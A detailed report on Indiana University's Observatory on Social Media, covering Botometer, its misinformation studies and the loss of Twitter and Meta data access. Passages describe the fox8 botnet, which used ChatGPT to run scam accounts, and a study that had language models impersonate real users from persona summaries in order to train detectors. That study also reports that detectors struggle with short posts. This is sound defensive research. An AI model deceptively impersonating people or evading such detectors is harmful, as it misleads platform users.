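# Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media and the loss of platform data access

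## What did the observatory use Twitter data for?

The Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe) is a research center at Indiana University that studies online manipulation and misinformation and builds free public tools for examining them. Its co-founder, the computer scientist Filippo Menczer, worked with colleagues on its forerunner, Truthy, which McKelvey and Menczer described as an observatory holding Twitter discourse from August 2010 onward. A public website launched in May 2016. In 2019 Indiana University announced a $6 million center to expand the project, with Menczer as director and $3 million from the Knight Foundation, a nonprofit funder. The center was to study how information and misinformation spread online and to help students, journalists and citizens recognize attempts to manipulate public opinion. Much of the observatory's work used data that Twitter provided for free until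 2023. Its Facebook and Instagram data came from a free Meta tool that closed in August 2024.

### What Twitter gave researchers

An application programming interface, or API, lets a program read data from a platform or post to it. A program that requests tweets through Twitter's API gets back records it can count and sort, which include each tweet's text, the time, the author's ID number and, for a retweet, the account being retweeted. A program can also send Twitter a message to publish, which is how an automated account can tweet all night with nobody at the keyboard. The observatory's research depended mostly on reading data, often to study accounts whose owners had automated the posting.

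A program could read tweets by searching for existing ones or by opening a stream that delivered new ones as people posted them. OSoMe mainly used a stream. Twitter gave some academic labs elevated access to what it described as a random 10% of all public tweets, roughly 50 million a day. In *OSoMe*, Davis and colleagues (2016) put the stored collection at about 70 billion tweets. It had passed 100 billion by the time of the 2019 announcement.

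The sample had flaws that nobody outside Twitter could measure. Davis and colleagues pointed out that Twitter never disclosed how it drew the 10%, and even a perfectly random sample of tweets over-represents people who tweet a lot. Twitter could also change the data without meaning to affect research. The share of tweets with exact coordinates, which the observatory's maps relied on, fell from about 3% to 0.3% when Twitter's mobile apps stopped sharing users' locations by default.

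Under Twitter's terms, the observatory also had to erase tweets that their authors deleted, and with few exceptions it could give outsiders only the ID numbers of tweets. Anyone who wanted the text then had to use those IDs to retrieve it from Twitter's API, a step researchers call rehydration. Outsiders could therefore get the text of a published dataset only while the API stayed open. Researchers at the university, however, could retrieve full content from the previous 18 months through a portal that CNetS, the university's network research center, announced in *OSoMe for all IU researchers*.

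Academics elsewhere had been getting better access to Twitter data until that access ended. In January 2021 Twitter opened a free track for academic research, which Tornes (2021) described in *Enabling the future of academic research with the Twitter API*. Approved researchers could search the entire public archive, previously a paid product, and collect up to 10 million tweets a month, 20 times the standard allowance. They had to be graduate students or staff at an academic institution, describe a specific project and keep it non-commercial. Twitter reviewed each application by hand.

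### How Botometer scored an account

Botometer, the observatory's best-known tool, estimated how closely a Twitter account's behavior resembled that of automated accounts. It dated from 2014 and was handling about 250,000 queries a day by 2022, according to *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), a tutorial on the tool's fourth version. Botometer needed data from Twitter to answer each query.

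A user logged in to Botometer with a Twitter account and entered the handle of the account to check. Botometer then requested from Twitter that account's 200 most recent tweets and recent tweets by other people that mentioned it. It used this data to compute more than 1,000 numerical features in six classes: the user's profile, friends, network, timing, content and language, and sentiment. Some features were simple, such as the length of the screen name or the age of the account, while others counted the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the tweets.

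The resulting numbers went into a random forest, a machine learning model made up of many rules learned from examples. The examples were accounts that people or automated methods had already labeled as human or bot. Each rule uses some of the features to vote on which group the account resembles more. The votes produce a bot score between 0 and 1, which the website displayed on a scale from 0 to 5. Because different kinds of bots behave differently, the fourth version ran a separate forest for each kind in its training data, plus one for humans, and combined their results.

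A Botometer score of 0.7 means that an account looks more bot-like than one scoring 0.3, not that it has a 70% chance of being a bot. For users who wanted a probability, Botometer offered a second figure that also accounted for how common bots are on Twitter. In the tutorial's example, 90% of accounts scoring above 0.96 are bots, so if a researcher flagged every account above that score, one in ten of them would be human.

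In tests on labeled accounts, the model had an AUC of 0.99, meaning that a randomly chosen bot had a 99% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen human. But the labels are themselves judgments, since researchers have no agreed definition of a social bot, and accuracy can drop on accounts unlike those in the training data. Scores also change as an account posts new material. An automated account may be harmless, yet some users cited Botometer results against people they disagreed with. Yang and colleagues accuse some critics of cherry-picking small sets of misclassified accounts to discredit the whole field, but their own caveats support much of the criticism about scoring single accounts. They recommend comparing the scores of large groups.

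The result can also depend on the score above which a researcher counts an account as a likely bot. The tutorial compares tweets about two cryptocurrencies, Shiba Inu and Floki, with tweets about Apple stock. With a threshold of 0.5, both cryptocurrencies had more tweets from likely bots than Apple did. With a threshold of 0.7, Apple had more than either, because the cryptocurrency accounts clustered around 0.6 while Apple's smaller group of suspicious accounts scored closer to 1.

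Twitter also limited how quickly researchers could check accounts. One app key could check at most 43,200 a day, so a study of several million accounts could take months. The observatory therefore built BotometerLite, which used only the profile information that Twitter attached to every tweet. It had less information to work with, but once a researcher had the tweets, it could score the accounts without further requests to Twitter, even in archived data.

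The observatory had several smaller tools besides Botometer. Hoaxy visualized how articles spread online and, according to the DISARM Framework's entry *Indiana University*, could search claims and fact-checks back to 2016. BotAmp compared how much likely bots were amplifying two Twitter conversations. *Fakey*, by Micallef, Avram and colleagues, describes a news literacy game of the same name that imitated a social media feed. CoVaxxy, introduced in the Observatory on Social Media's *CoVaxxy dashboard monitors vaccine misinformation and hesitancy* (2021), let users compare vaccine misinformation on Twitter with vaccine uptake and refusal in each US state.

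### Measuring misinformation by its source

Because no team can fact-check 50 million tweets a day, the Observatory on Social Media, like many other research groups, judged the website a post linked to rather than the individual claim. A low-credibility source is a site that looks like a news outlet but lacks a news outlet's working methods or intent. The observatory's *Annual Report 2022-2023* lists three criteria that such a site must meet: a low credibility rating, a category such as "conspiracy/pseudoscience" or "questionable/fake news", and a low or very low factual score. The ratings come from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent reviewer of news sites, so the observatory does not pick the list itself.

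Researchers use this measure because a computer can apply it to millions of links. It misses false claims that carry no link or that link to a respectable outlet, and it counts accurate articles on bad sites as misinformation, so the absolute level of misinformation it gives means little. In *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020), Yang, Pierri and colleagues noted that estimates of the share of COVID-19 misinformation on social media ranged from 1% to 70% depending on the method, and argued for fixing one definition and using it to make comparisons.

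They compared Twitter with Facebook, using CrowdTangle for the Facebook data. CrowdTangle, which Facebook bought in 2016 and made free, was a tool for searching and tracking public posts. It covered more than 7 million Facebook pages, groups and verified profiles and more than 2 million Instagram accounts, chosen mostly for the size of their following. For each post it gave the time, the publisher and the number of likes, comments and shares. It left out ordinary personal profiles, private groups and posts that Facebook had removed, and it did not show how many people saw a post.

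The team searched 53 million tweets and 37 million Facebook posts about the pandemic from January to October 2020 for links to 674 low-credibility sites. For every 100 links to a set of 22 mainstream news and health sites, there were about 32 links to low-credibility sites on Twitter and about 21 on Facebook. The researchers could look for bots among the sharers on Twitter, but not on Facebook, because CrowdTangle, which supplied the Facebook data, reported only how many times people had shared each link and not who had shared it.

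### Misinformation and vaccine hesitancy

The observatory's most prominent result from this period came from combining Twitter data with health records. In *Online misinformation is linked to early COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy and refusal*, Pierri, Perry and colleagues (2022) asked whether parts of the United States that shared more vaccine misinformation were also slower to vaccinate. They started with 55 million tweets about vaccines from 4 January to 25 March 2021, part of the dataset that DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2021) had published in *CoVaxxy*. They could match about 1.67 million of the users who posted them to a US state. For each of these users, they calculated the share of vaccine tweets that linked to low-credibility sources, then averaged those shares by state or county.

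Vaccination figures came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and hesitancy figures came from more than 22 million responses to a daily survey of Facebook users. The statistical models adjusted for factors including poverty, age, ethnicity, COVID-19 deaths and the Republican share of the vote.

States with more misinformation had lower vaccination rates (a correlation of −0.49) and, after the adjustments, more hesitancy. Misinformation and Republican vote share together accounted for nearly half the variation in vaccination rates between states. In the 548 counties with enough data, the link between misinformation and hesitancy was strongest in Democratic areas. Hesitancy in Republican counties was already near 30%, which may have left little room for it to rise. The models predicted about 20% lower uptake in states with the most misinformation than in states with the least.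 Among Democratic counties, the same comparison gave about 67% more hesitancy.

The team also tested which came first, using a method called Granger causality. It compares two forecasts of a region's hesitancy on a given day. One uses only the region's hesitancy over the previous six days. The other adds the misinformation shared on those days:

hesitancy(t) = Σ [aᵢ × hesitancy(t − i) + bᵢ × misinformation(t − i)] + error, for i = 1 to 6

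If the second forecast has reliably smaller errors, misinformation helps predict later hesitancy. The researchers tested this by shuffling the misinformation data 10,000 times and counting how often the shuffled data improved the forecast as much as the real data. The improvement was clear for counties (p < 0.001) and borderline for states (p = 0.0519), with hesitancy rising about two to six days after the posts.

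Despite its name, the test shows prediction, not cause. A local event could have prompted the tweets first and the doubts a few days later. People who already distrust vaccines are also more likely to post against them, and the study measured what people shared, not what their neighbors saw. Pierri and colleagues wrote that their analyses alone did not demonstrate causation. John Bryden, a co-author who was then the observatory's executive director, told Tech Policy Press that a causal link was difficult to establish but might exist.

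A follow-up paper, *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths* (2024), tried to estimate the causal effect by fitting an epidemic model to estimates of how much antivaccine content people in each county were exposed to on Twitter. According to the observatory's annual report, the paper attributed about 750,000 vaccine refusals between February and August 2021, and at least 430 deaths, to that exposure. These figures depend on how well the model infers cause from observational data. Researchers could not have attempted the analysis without the tweets.

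### Five platforms in one election

The observatory made its widest use of open access just before that access ended. For the 2022 US midterm elections, it collected posts from Twitter, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and the message board 4chan from 1 October to 25 December, and tracked 1,011 candidates for Congress. *A Multi-Platform Collection of Social Media Posts* (Aiyappa, DeVerna and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting dataset, MEIU22. Each source needed its own collection method, but the team used the same keyword list for all of them except 4chan, where it took every thread it could get from the politics board.

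| Source | How the team got the data | Posts matching keywords | What it could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Twitter's streaming API, live | 6,242,412 | Tweet IDs |
| Facebook | CrowdTangle, each morning for the previous day | 304,106 | Links to posts |
| Instagram | CrowdTangle, as for Facebook | 35,314 | Links to posts |
| Reddit | Pushshift, a separate archive of Reddit | 160,773 | Full posts and comments |
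| 4chan | 4chan's own API, every 5 to 10 minutes | No keyword search | Full threads |
| Facebook and Instagram ads | Meta's Ad Library API | 5,352 | IDs of the pages showing the ads |

The candidates added about 638,000 tweets and 259,000 Facebook posts, reaching back to June. Much of the raw keyword data was irrelevant. On some days more than half the matching posts were about something else, such as fans voting in the American Music Awards or an election in the Indian state of Gujarat. Hand checks of the cleaned data found that about nine in ten posts concerned the midterms.

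YouTube, TikTok, Parler and Truth Social are missing, mainly because they offered no way for a program to collect the data. The team published its code for the platforms it covered so that others could repeat the work in later elections. By the time the paper appeared, Twitter had decided to end free access for research, so Aiyappa and colleagues warned readers that they might no longer be able to retrieve tweets from the tweet IDs, and offered to supply the raw data on reasonable request.

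## What was lost when Twitter and Meta closed access?

On 2 February 2023 Twitter announced that free access to its API would end a week later. Elon Musk, who had taken over the company the previous October, tweeted that access might cost $100 a month. Hendrix reported in *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research* (2023) that the aim was to limit abuse by "scammers & opinion manipulators".

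Free access continued past the deadline. Twitter moved the date to 13 February, according to *Twitter’s API Crackdown Will Hit More Than Just Bots* (Stokel-Walker, 2023). It published new prices in March. The observatory could still stream live tweets on 1 June, but lost its access soon afterwards.

Under the March prices, a program on the free tier could post a little but not read tweets, the online publication Indicator reported. For $100 a month it could read 10,000 tweets, while the observatory's old stream had delivered roughly 50 million a day. In an opinion piece in The Hill, *A new Twitter policy cripples journalists’ efforts to halt disinformation*, Shannon Jankowski of the free-expression group PEN America wrote that the tools' operators might have to pay up to $42,000 a month for the same data as before, or less of it.

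Musk publicly blamed bots, but Twitter also had an obvious commercial interest in charging. Libby Hemphill, who studies social media at the University of Michigan, told Hendrix that she understood the need to make money from the data, but called a week's notice "ridiculous". In the trade press, Swipe Insight's *X Revamps API Pricing for More Flexible Developer Access* describes the price rises as mainly an attempt to keep AI projects from using the platform's data. That is plausible, since public posts have become valuable training material. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025), a report by academics, journalists and civil society experts, notes that platforms have restricted researchers while earning more from the same data, including from AI training.

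None of these reasons obviously required Twitter to cut off academics, who already had a separate, non-commercial track. Keeping it open would have taken some staff time and meant giving up whatever fees universities might have paid.

### The proposal to charge for posting

Kai-Cheng Yang, who led Botometer's development, told Hendrix that even a very low price would "destroy our current model". The observatory would have to shut down its tools or charge people to use them. It gave the same warning in a Twitter thread on 6 February, and proposed that Twitter charge programs to post but let them read for free.

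Restricting posting rather than reading would have better suited Musk's stated purpose of stopping spam bots. Bots do their damage by posting, while the people trying to catch them mostly need to read. Yet Twitter's new free tier let programs post but not read. Twitter limited how much a program could post for free, which would hinder a bot that tweets all day, but an operator with many accounts could spread the tweets among them.

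A posting fee would have missed a lot of bots too. Yang said that many bot makers on the black market control Twitter's own app through simulated Android phones, so they don't use the API and wouldn't have to pay. The fee would also apply to useful automated accounts, such as those that warn of natural disasters. Twitter could exempt these, and according to Jankowski it did restore free access for government and publicly owned services that tweet alerts.

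X now charges for both. In its July 2026 price list, a plain post cost $0.015 and a post containing a link cost $0.20. In 2023, the observatory discovered "fox8", a botnet of 1,140 accounts with about 150 tweets each. At X's 2026 prices, posting all those tweets would have cost about $2,600 without links, which is not much for a scam of that size, or about $34,000 if every tweet had contained a link. The link price might well deter people who use bots to send traffic to dubious websites, provided that they post through the API.

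### What Botometer would cost at today's prices

After 2023, X moved to flat-rate plans at $200 and $5,000, then replaced them with charges for each item a program reads or posts (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). X's terms list hobbyists, commercial prototypes and small applications as the intended uses of the new option, but do not mention academic research. X presented the change as a way to win back independent developers, although heise online's *Usage-based instead of flat rate* warned that even moderate use would soon cost as much as the old plans.

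The old Botometer read an account's 200 most recent posts, which would cost $1 per check at X's July price of $0.005 per post. Xpoz, a company that sells social media data, found that price unchanged on 4 October 2026 (Xpoz, 2026). Checking an active account would cost somewhat more, because Botometer also read posts that mentioned the account and X charges $0.01 to look up a user. The cost would be lower for an account with fewer than 200 posts.

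Yang and colleagues reported roughly 250,000 queries a day. If each one needed fresh data, the posts alone would now cost $250,000 a day. X does not charge a customer twice for reading the same post within a day, so repeat checks of popular accounts would lower the total. But even 100,000 paid checks a day would cost $100,000, or about $36 million a year, which is six times the $6 million used to set up the center.

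X also limits how many posts a pay-per-use customer can buy each month. The limit was 2 million in July 2026, according to X's *Usage and Billing*. X had raised it to 3 million by 4 October, according to Xpoz, and X's own pricing page showed the same limit in late November. Three million posts are enough for 15,000 Botometer checks. At 100,000 checks a day, Botometer would reach the monthly limit in under four hours. Buying more posts requires an enterprise contract, for which X sets custom prices.

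| Period | Twitter's or X's terms | Checks of 200 posts each |
|---|---|---|
| Before the closure | Free | Up to 43,200 a day per app key |
| March 2023, $100 tier | 10,000 posts a month | 50 a month |
| July 2026 | $0.005 per post, up to 2 million a month | 10,000 a month for $10,000 |
| October 2026 | $0.005 per post, up to 3 million a month | 15,000 a month for $15,000 |

BotometerLite, the version that needs only profile information, would cost far less to run, at about a cent per account. That is still $2,500 a day for 250,000 accounts, and the observatory was giving the results away. Yang's warning about "even a very low price" was therefore well founded, because a university lab can't afford to pay a fee for every visitor to a free website, even one that a company would barely notice.

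### Meta closes CrowdTangle

Access to Facebook and Instagram data lasted about a year longer. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle and directed researchers to its replacement, the Meta Content Library.

Meta argued that the library offered fuller data than CrowdTangle, including how many times people had viewed a post. The view counts are an improvement, since CrowdTangle's users had to guess how many people had seen a false claim from how many had reacted to it.

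However, access is narrower. When CrowdTangle closed, Meta was accepting applications from researchers at universities and nonprofits, which shut out most commercial newsrooms. Approved researchers work with the data in a controlled environment and cannot download all of it. Meta can defend this restriction on privacy grounds, and it may not matter much to a team writing a single paper, but it is a serious problem for a public dashboard, which has to export new data every month and show named accounts to any visitor.

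The closures also ended side-by-side comparisons like the one the observatory made during the 2022 midterms. The Knight-Georgetown Institute lists Meta, Reddit and X among the platforms that have since eliminated data tools researchers once used widely.

### The dashboard that lost both its sources

Top FIBers, a dashboard the observatory launched in May 2023, lost its Twitter data within weeks. Each month it listed the ten Twitter accounts and ten Facebook accounts that did the most to spread links to low-credibility sources. The Twitter list used the 10% stream, according to the documentation in OSoMe's *top FIBers*.

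The dashboard ranked accounts by their False Information Broadcaster (FIB) index. An account's index is the largest number n for which it has shared at least n posts linking to low-credibility sources that were each reshared at least n times. For example, an account with five such posts, reshared 50, 12, 4, 3 and 1 times, has an index of 3, because at least three of the posts have three or more reshares, but fewer than four have four or more. An account with a single such post has an index of 1 even if people reshared it a million times, so accounts that repeatedly spread these posts rank above those that went viral once. The index is modeled on the h-index, which scores academics by their papers and citations.

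The index had done well in a test by DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*. They took 2.4 million tweets with links to low-credibility sources from the 10% sample for January to October 2020. Using only the first two months, they ranked 47,012 accounts separately by FIB index, total retweets of their low-credibility posts, number of followers, and bot score. They then removed accounts one by one from the top of each list and measured how much of the misinformation in the following eight months disappeared with them.

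The best ranking of accounts lets a platform remove the most misinformation by removing the fewest accounts. Ranking accounts by FIB index or retweet count came close to the best possible ranking, which the team worked out from the later data. Ranking them by follower count or bot score did worse. Superspreaders in one month tend to be superspreaders in the next, so a monthly list of them is useful to journalists and platform moderators. About half of the top superspreaders were political accounts, and the team found signs that Twitter was overlooking verified accounts with very large followings.

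The rankings seem to have stopped in two stages. Indiana University's *Top FIB Misinformation Superspreaders* (2024), a public archive of the monthly top 50, was last updated on 1 August 2024. Its file sizes suggest that it holds lists for both Twitter and Facebook from January 2022 to June 2023, and then only for Facebook until July 2024. Those dates fit the loss of Twitter data and then of CrowdTangle, although the university posted no explanation with the archive.

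### Other tools and projects

Hoaxy had also stopped working by the time Jankowski wrote, and the observatory expected Botometer to stop working too within days. OSoMe's *Archived Projects* now lists BotAmp and BotSlayer as unavailable. BotSlayer let people set up their own system for spotting coordinated accounts on Twitter.

The loss of Twitter data also forced the observatory to change a project funded by the Open Technology Fund, which supports internet freedom projects. The fund was paying the observatory to make its tools more robust and easier to use, and to add features. The two organizations rewrote the project so that the money would go toward keeping the tools viable, according to the Observatory on Social Media's annual report. The observatory also began developing a tool for platforms other than Twitter.

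Some of the lost research depended on monitoring Twitter closely over time. In one study, the observatory's researchers analyzed more than a billion deletions by over 11 million accounts. They found coordinated networks repeatedly liking and unliking posts that were later deleted, apparently to manipulate Twitter's ranking algorithms. According to the annual report, this kind of research is no longer possible on Twitter.

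### A botnet that gave itself away

A study from the last months of access, *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023), shows what free data let a small team do. It began with a bot operator's mistake. When ChatGPT refuses a request, it often describes itself as an AI language model, and a carelessly run bot will tweet the refusal. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" from October 2022 to April 2023 and got 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

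The researchers checked a random 100 of these accounts by hand, and 76 probably belonged to people who were just sharing something ChatGPT had written. But some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, which looked like news outlets, copied their articles from real publishers and urged visitors to install suspicious software. The team collected all 1,140 accounts that had linked to any of the three sites and named the group fox8 after one of them.

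The fox8 accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They posted stolen selfies and followed, retweeted and replied to each other. The chance that one replied to another was about 0.2%, compared with 0.016% in a group of other accounts that had also tweeted the phrase "as an AI language model". Of 1,205 tweets that revealed the accounts were bots, 81% were refusals to write something harmful. Harmless requests rarely produce a refusal, so this figure does not mean that most of the botnet's output was harmful.

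Botometer missed almost all of the fox8 bots. The observatory had trained it before ChatGPT came out, and the accounts looked human when scored one at a time. OpenAI's own detector for AI-written text did better in a test on the fox8 bots and an equal number of human accounts. But when Yang and Menczer applied it to 1,986 random accounts, it flagged 815 as bots. They examined the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. The detector had misclassified very short tweets, such as "thank you", as AI-written.

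Bots were already getting past the observatory's best-known tool while the API was open. But to retrain a detector, researchers need new examples of the bots it misses, and Yang and Menczer found theirs through the kind of open-ended search that free access allowed. They warned that it might become impossible to repeat the analysis or find new bots of this type.

That now looks too pessimistic for a single study, judging by price alone. The team retrieved up to 200 tweets from each of the 9,112 accounts and, for the fox8 accounts, lists of their followers and the accounts they followed. At X's July 2026 prices, the search, the tweets and the lists would cost up to about $11,600. A funded lab could pay that once it knew what to look for, but it would find it much harder to justify paying for a dozen searches that turn up nothing.

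### Counting fake faces before the cutoff

The second study, *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces* (Yang, Singh and Menczer, 2024), estimates how many Twitter accounts used a face made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of AI image generator. This required a random sample, which the researchers collected just before Twitter closed access. On 1 June 2023 they recorded tweets from Twitter's 1% live stream, which gave them 254,275 active users.

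GANs of this type put the eyes in the same place in every picture. The team therefore located the eyes in each profile photo and measured how far they were from the expected spots:

G = (‖L − L*‖ + ‖R − R*‖) / (2√2)

Here L and R are the positions of the left and right eyes, and L* and R* are their average positions in 10,000 faces known to be AI-generated. With the picture's width and height both set to 1, G runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1. The team counted any photo with G below 0.02 as a candidate. That cutoff caught 99.4% of the fake profiles they had already identified on Twitter, but it also caught real people whose eyes happened to be near those average positions.

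Two of the researchers independently examined the remaining 1,181 candidates for signs such as earrings melting into ears or impossible hats. Both judged 54 of them highly likely to be fake, and 113 at least likely. These counts correspond to 0.021% to 0.044% of active users, or about 8,500 to 17,900 accounts on a typical day. The researchers call this a lower bound because they could have missed edited pictures, and newer image generators leave different traces.

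Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) reached a similar figure using a different detection method. In *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, they examined nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures and found that 0.052% were AI-generated. They left accounts with the default picture out of the total, which raises the percentage a little. The agreement makes it more believable that accounts with AI-generated faces were rare but numbered in the thousands.

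Yang and colleagues also studied 1,420 fake-face accounts in detail, including 1,066 that retweeted the same set of accounts and 246 that posted scams involving Elon Musk. They gathered most of the data through the API, but after it closed they had to copy what they needed by hand from Twitter's website. The one group they dated after the closure has 67 accounts.

To convert percentages into numbers of accounts, they used other researchers' collection of all 375 million tweets from a single day in September 2022. At X's current price, that many tweets would cost nearly $1.9 million, and the number is 125 times what a pay-per-use customer may read in a month. A sample like the one from 1 June 2023 would cost much less. However, X's July 2026 list of services that count toward usage includes searches, timelines and filtered streams but no random sample of all posts.

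## What do the observatory's tools run on now?

Most of the observatory's tools now use either Twitter data it stored before the closure or posts from platforms that programs can still read. A newer tool simulates social media without real users. None of these provides a current view of a very large platform, which the old Twitter stream did.

### Stored Twitter data

The observatory disabled the original Botometer website after Twitter ended free data access. In February 2024 the observatory revived it as Botometer X, which it said had "only minimal functionality" compared with the original. Botometer X runs in archival mode, so it looks up stored results instead of requesting data from X. The archive holds more than a billion bot scores, which the observatory calculated from data collected before June 2023.

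The scores come from the BotometerLite model, according to OSoMe's *Botometer X Python API*, the documentation for the tool's software package. Because that model needs only profile information, the observatory could score accounts without requesting their recent posts, which probably made such a large archive possible.

Users can look up many accounts at once and don't need an X developer account. Each result shows when the observatory calculated the score. In the documentation's example, the observatory's own account scored 0.21 on 25 May 2023.

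That score describes the profile as it was in May 2023. It stays the same even if the account's owner has since sold it or handed it over to a chatbot. For studies of older events, such as the vaccine debate of 2021, a score from 2023 may be more useful than one from today. A second researcher who looks up the same account should also get the same number.

It is less clear whether researchers can still get new scores for X accounts. Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*, an entry in the university's data catalog, describes an API that can retrieve stored scores or calculate new ones from data the user provides. The package documentation explains only how to retrieve stored scores. If the API still calculates new scores, researchers could buy account profiles from X for about a cent each, or about $100 for 10,000 accounts, and submit them for scoring. The catalog entry has no date, so anyone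 planning a study that depends on new scores should test this function first.

The observatory also kept old posts. Barney's Tavern, a search tool it launched in 2025, covers 34 billion social media posts. The observatory's tweet collection had already passed 100 billion in 2019, so the tool can't cover all of it. As of the observatory's 2024–2025 annual report, only Indiana University users could search Barney's Tavern. Twitter's old terms are a likely reason, since they let the observatory give outsiders little more than tweet IDs.

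### Platforms that programs can still read

Mastodon is a network of independently run servers, called instances, that exchange posts with each other. This means no single owner can close it to researchers the way Musk closed Twitter, but researchers also can't get all of its posts from one feed. The observatory started collecting posts in August 2023, about two months after it lost the Twitter stream. It began with two of the largest instances and later expanded to more than 50 of the most active ones, according to Indiana University's *Mastodon Archive*. By November 2024, the compressed collection took up 475 gigabytes. Researchers can request access by explaining what they want it for.

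OSoMe Mastodon Search offers quick searches for keywords, accounts and hashtags across many instances. The newsletter Tools for Reporters recommends it in *Searching the wilds of Mastodon* but warns that a few parts of Mastodon are still hard to reach. The archive has a different gap because it covers the busiest instances, which are not a random sample, and could easily miss a community on a small one.

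Bluesky, which grew out of a project at Twitter, works much like Twitter and offers a "firehose", a live stream of its public posts. In this respect, researchers have better access to Bluesky than they ever had to Twitter, where the observatory's stream was only a 10% sample. OSoMe's *Open Source* page lists a program for collecting the Bluesky stream.

Bluesky's user base limits what researchers can study there. ROOST (2026), an organization that develops open-source safety tools, reports that Bluesky had about 39 million users in September 2025, up from about 15 million in November 2024. According to ABC News' *Bluesky finds with growth comes growing pains — and bots*, the 2024 US presidential election brought a surge of people who thought X was leaning too far to the right under Musk. Researchers comparing how conservatives and liberals share misinformation might find too few conservatives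 on Bluesky, and they can't assume that results from Bluesky also hold for X.

Hoaxy, the observatory's tool for visualizing how articles spread, also came back for a while. Its second version, Hoaxy2, could use Bluesky posts, or X posts if the user supplied a paid API key. This let the observatory keep an X option without paying for everyone's searches, but a student or local reporter who couldn't afford a key couldn't use it. The observatory retired Hoaxy in 2025 and told users to move to a new tool, OSoMeNet.

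OSoMeNet sends a user's query to the platforms' search APIs and draws the results as a network, which can show how posts spread between accounts or which items, such as hashtags, appear together. Users can replay the network's growth and, for Bluesky and Mastodon, hide accounts with few or many followers. On Bluesky and TikTok, each request returns a limited number of posts and users have to click to add more, according to a copy of the tool's FAQ in beSpacific's *OSoMeNet*. Someone who stops after the first batch could mistake part of the conversation for all of it.

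In October 2026 the observatory added Threads, Meta's rival to X, to its tool's data sources, which already included Bluesky, Mastodon, TikTok and the observatory's historical archive (OSoMe, 2026). The Threads networks tend to be sparse because of limits in Meta's API, and they leave out reposts and replies. Leaving out reposts severely limits a tool for studying how information spreads, because reposts are the main way it spreads. The tool can still help people find who is posting about a topic on Threads.

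After losing the Twitter data, the observatory also began building a tool to detect coordinated influence campaigns on other platforms, according to its 2022–2023 annual report. Coordiscope now appears to fill that role. Looking for coordination across accounts can catch bots that look human individually, such as those in the fox8 botnet. But researchers need posts from many accounts at once, which have become expensive to get on X.

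### Botometer Blue and the slop score

Botometer Blue, which the observatory released in October 2026, uses current data from Bluesky's API to give each Bluesky account two scores. The bot score is based on the account's profile and comes from a model similar to one the observatory had used on Twitter. The new "slop score" estimates how closely the account's recent posts resemble those of bots that use AI to write.

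An account's bot score and slop score can differ. An automated earthquake alert account might get a high bot score because of its profile but a low slop score because no language model wrote its posts. A person who has a chatbot write every post could get the opposite result. Neither score shows whether an account is trying to deceive anyone, and OSoMe presents both as signals of automation, not a definitive classification.

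The slop score builds on *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), by Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, including Menczer. Detectors of AI-written text do badly on short posts, and the team thought this was partly because most existing training datasets contain generic AI text or AI rewordings of real posts. A malicious operator would more likely tell a model to behave like a particular kind of person in a particular conversation, so the researchers did the same.

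They needed real people to imitate and found them on Reddit and Telegram rather than Twitter. They used Reddit posts and comments from before late 2018, which predate today's chatbots, and exported the histories of 16 public Telegram chats by hand in April 2025. Together, the two sources covered 36 channels and 17 languages.

For each user, the team set aside up to 20 of the most recent threads. A language model read up to ten of the user's earlier conversations and wrote a short persona that listed the languages the user wrote in and the topics they felt positive or negative about. The team then gave a second model the persona and one of the recent threads, and instructed it to reply in the user's place at about the same length as the real message. In one version of the task, the team also gave it the five earlier threads most similar to the current one, so that it could copy how the user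 wrote in such discussions.

Gemma-3n-E4B, with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion, wrote the replies. The team then replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks, which can give AI text away, unless the real user had used them before. The dataset has 73,521 real messages from 6,326 users. Most of the messages are paired with several imitations, for 263,594 pairs in total. The imitations were still a little shorter than the real messages, averaging 136 characters against 156, and had far fewer links.

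### How well the detectors worked

Trokhymovych and colleagues trained four detectors on part of this dataset. One used handcrafted linguistic features, and the other three were language models adapted to the task. They compared these with three detectors that need no training and two that had been trained on other datasets. They tested all nine on messages from users held out of the training data, and then on tweets from a dataset built around the fox8 botnet, which none of the detectors had been trained on.

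The table gives each detector's AUC. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

| Detector | Messages, new dataset | Messages, fox8 dataset | Accounts, fox8 dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GECScore (no training) | 0.646 | 0.593 | 0.811 |
| Binoculars (no training) | 0.665 | 0.550 | 0.688 |
| FastDetectGPT (no training) | 0.681 | 0.543 | 0.672 |
| OSM-Det (other data) | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
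| MultiSocial model (other data) | 0.700 | 0.582 | 0.744 |
| Linguistic features (new data) | 0.858 | 0.602 | 0.907 |
| mBERT (new data) | 0.961 | 0.720 | 0.989 |
| Gemma 3 1B (new data) | 0.964 | 0.722 | 0.941 |
| XLM-RoBERTa (new data) | 0.969 | 0.714 | 0.972 |

On single tweets from real accounts (the middle column), even the best detector reached only 0.722. The new detectors lost a lot of accuracy outside their own dataset, as the older ones had. OSM-Det, for instance, scored 0.999 on the kind of data it was trained on and 0.620 on the fox8 tweets. The new training data clearly helped, but single posts were still hard to classify.

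Scoring whole accounts worked much better. The team averaged the scores of each account's messages, which cancels out many of the errors, and the mBERT detector improved from 0.720 to 0.989. With only 20 messages per account, it still reached about 0.97. The slop score also rates an account from its recent posts, so a result based on three short posts is less reliable than one based on fifty.

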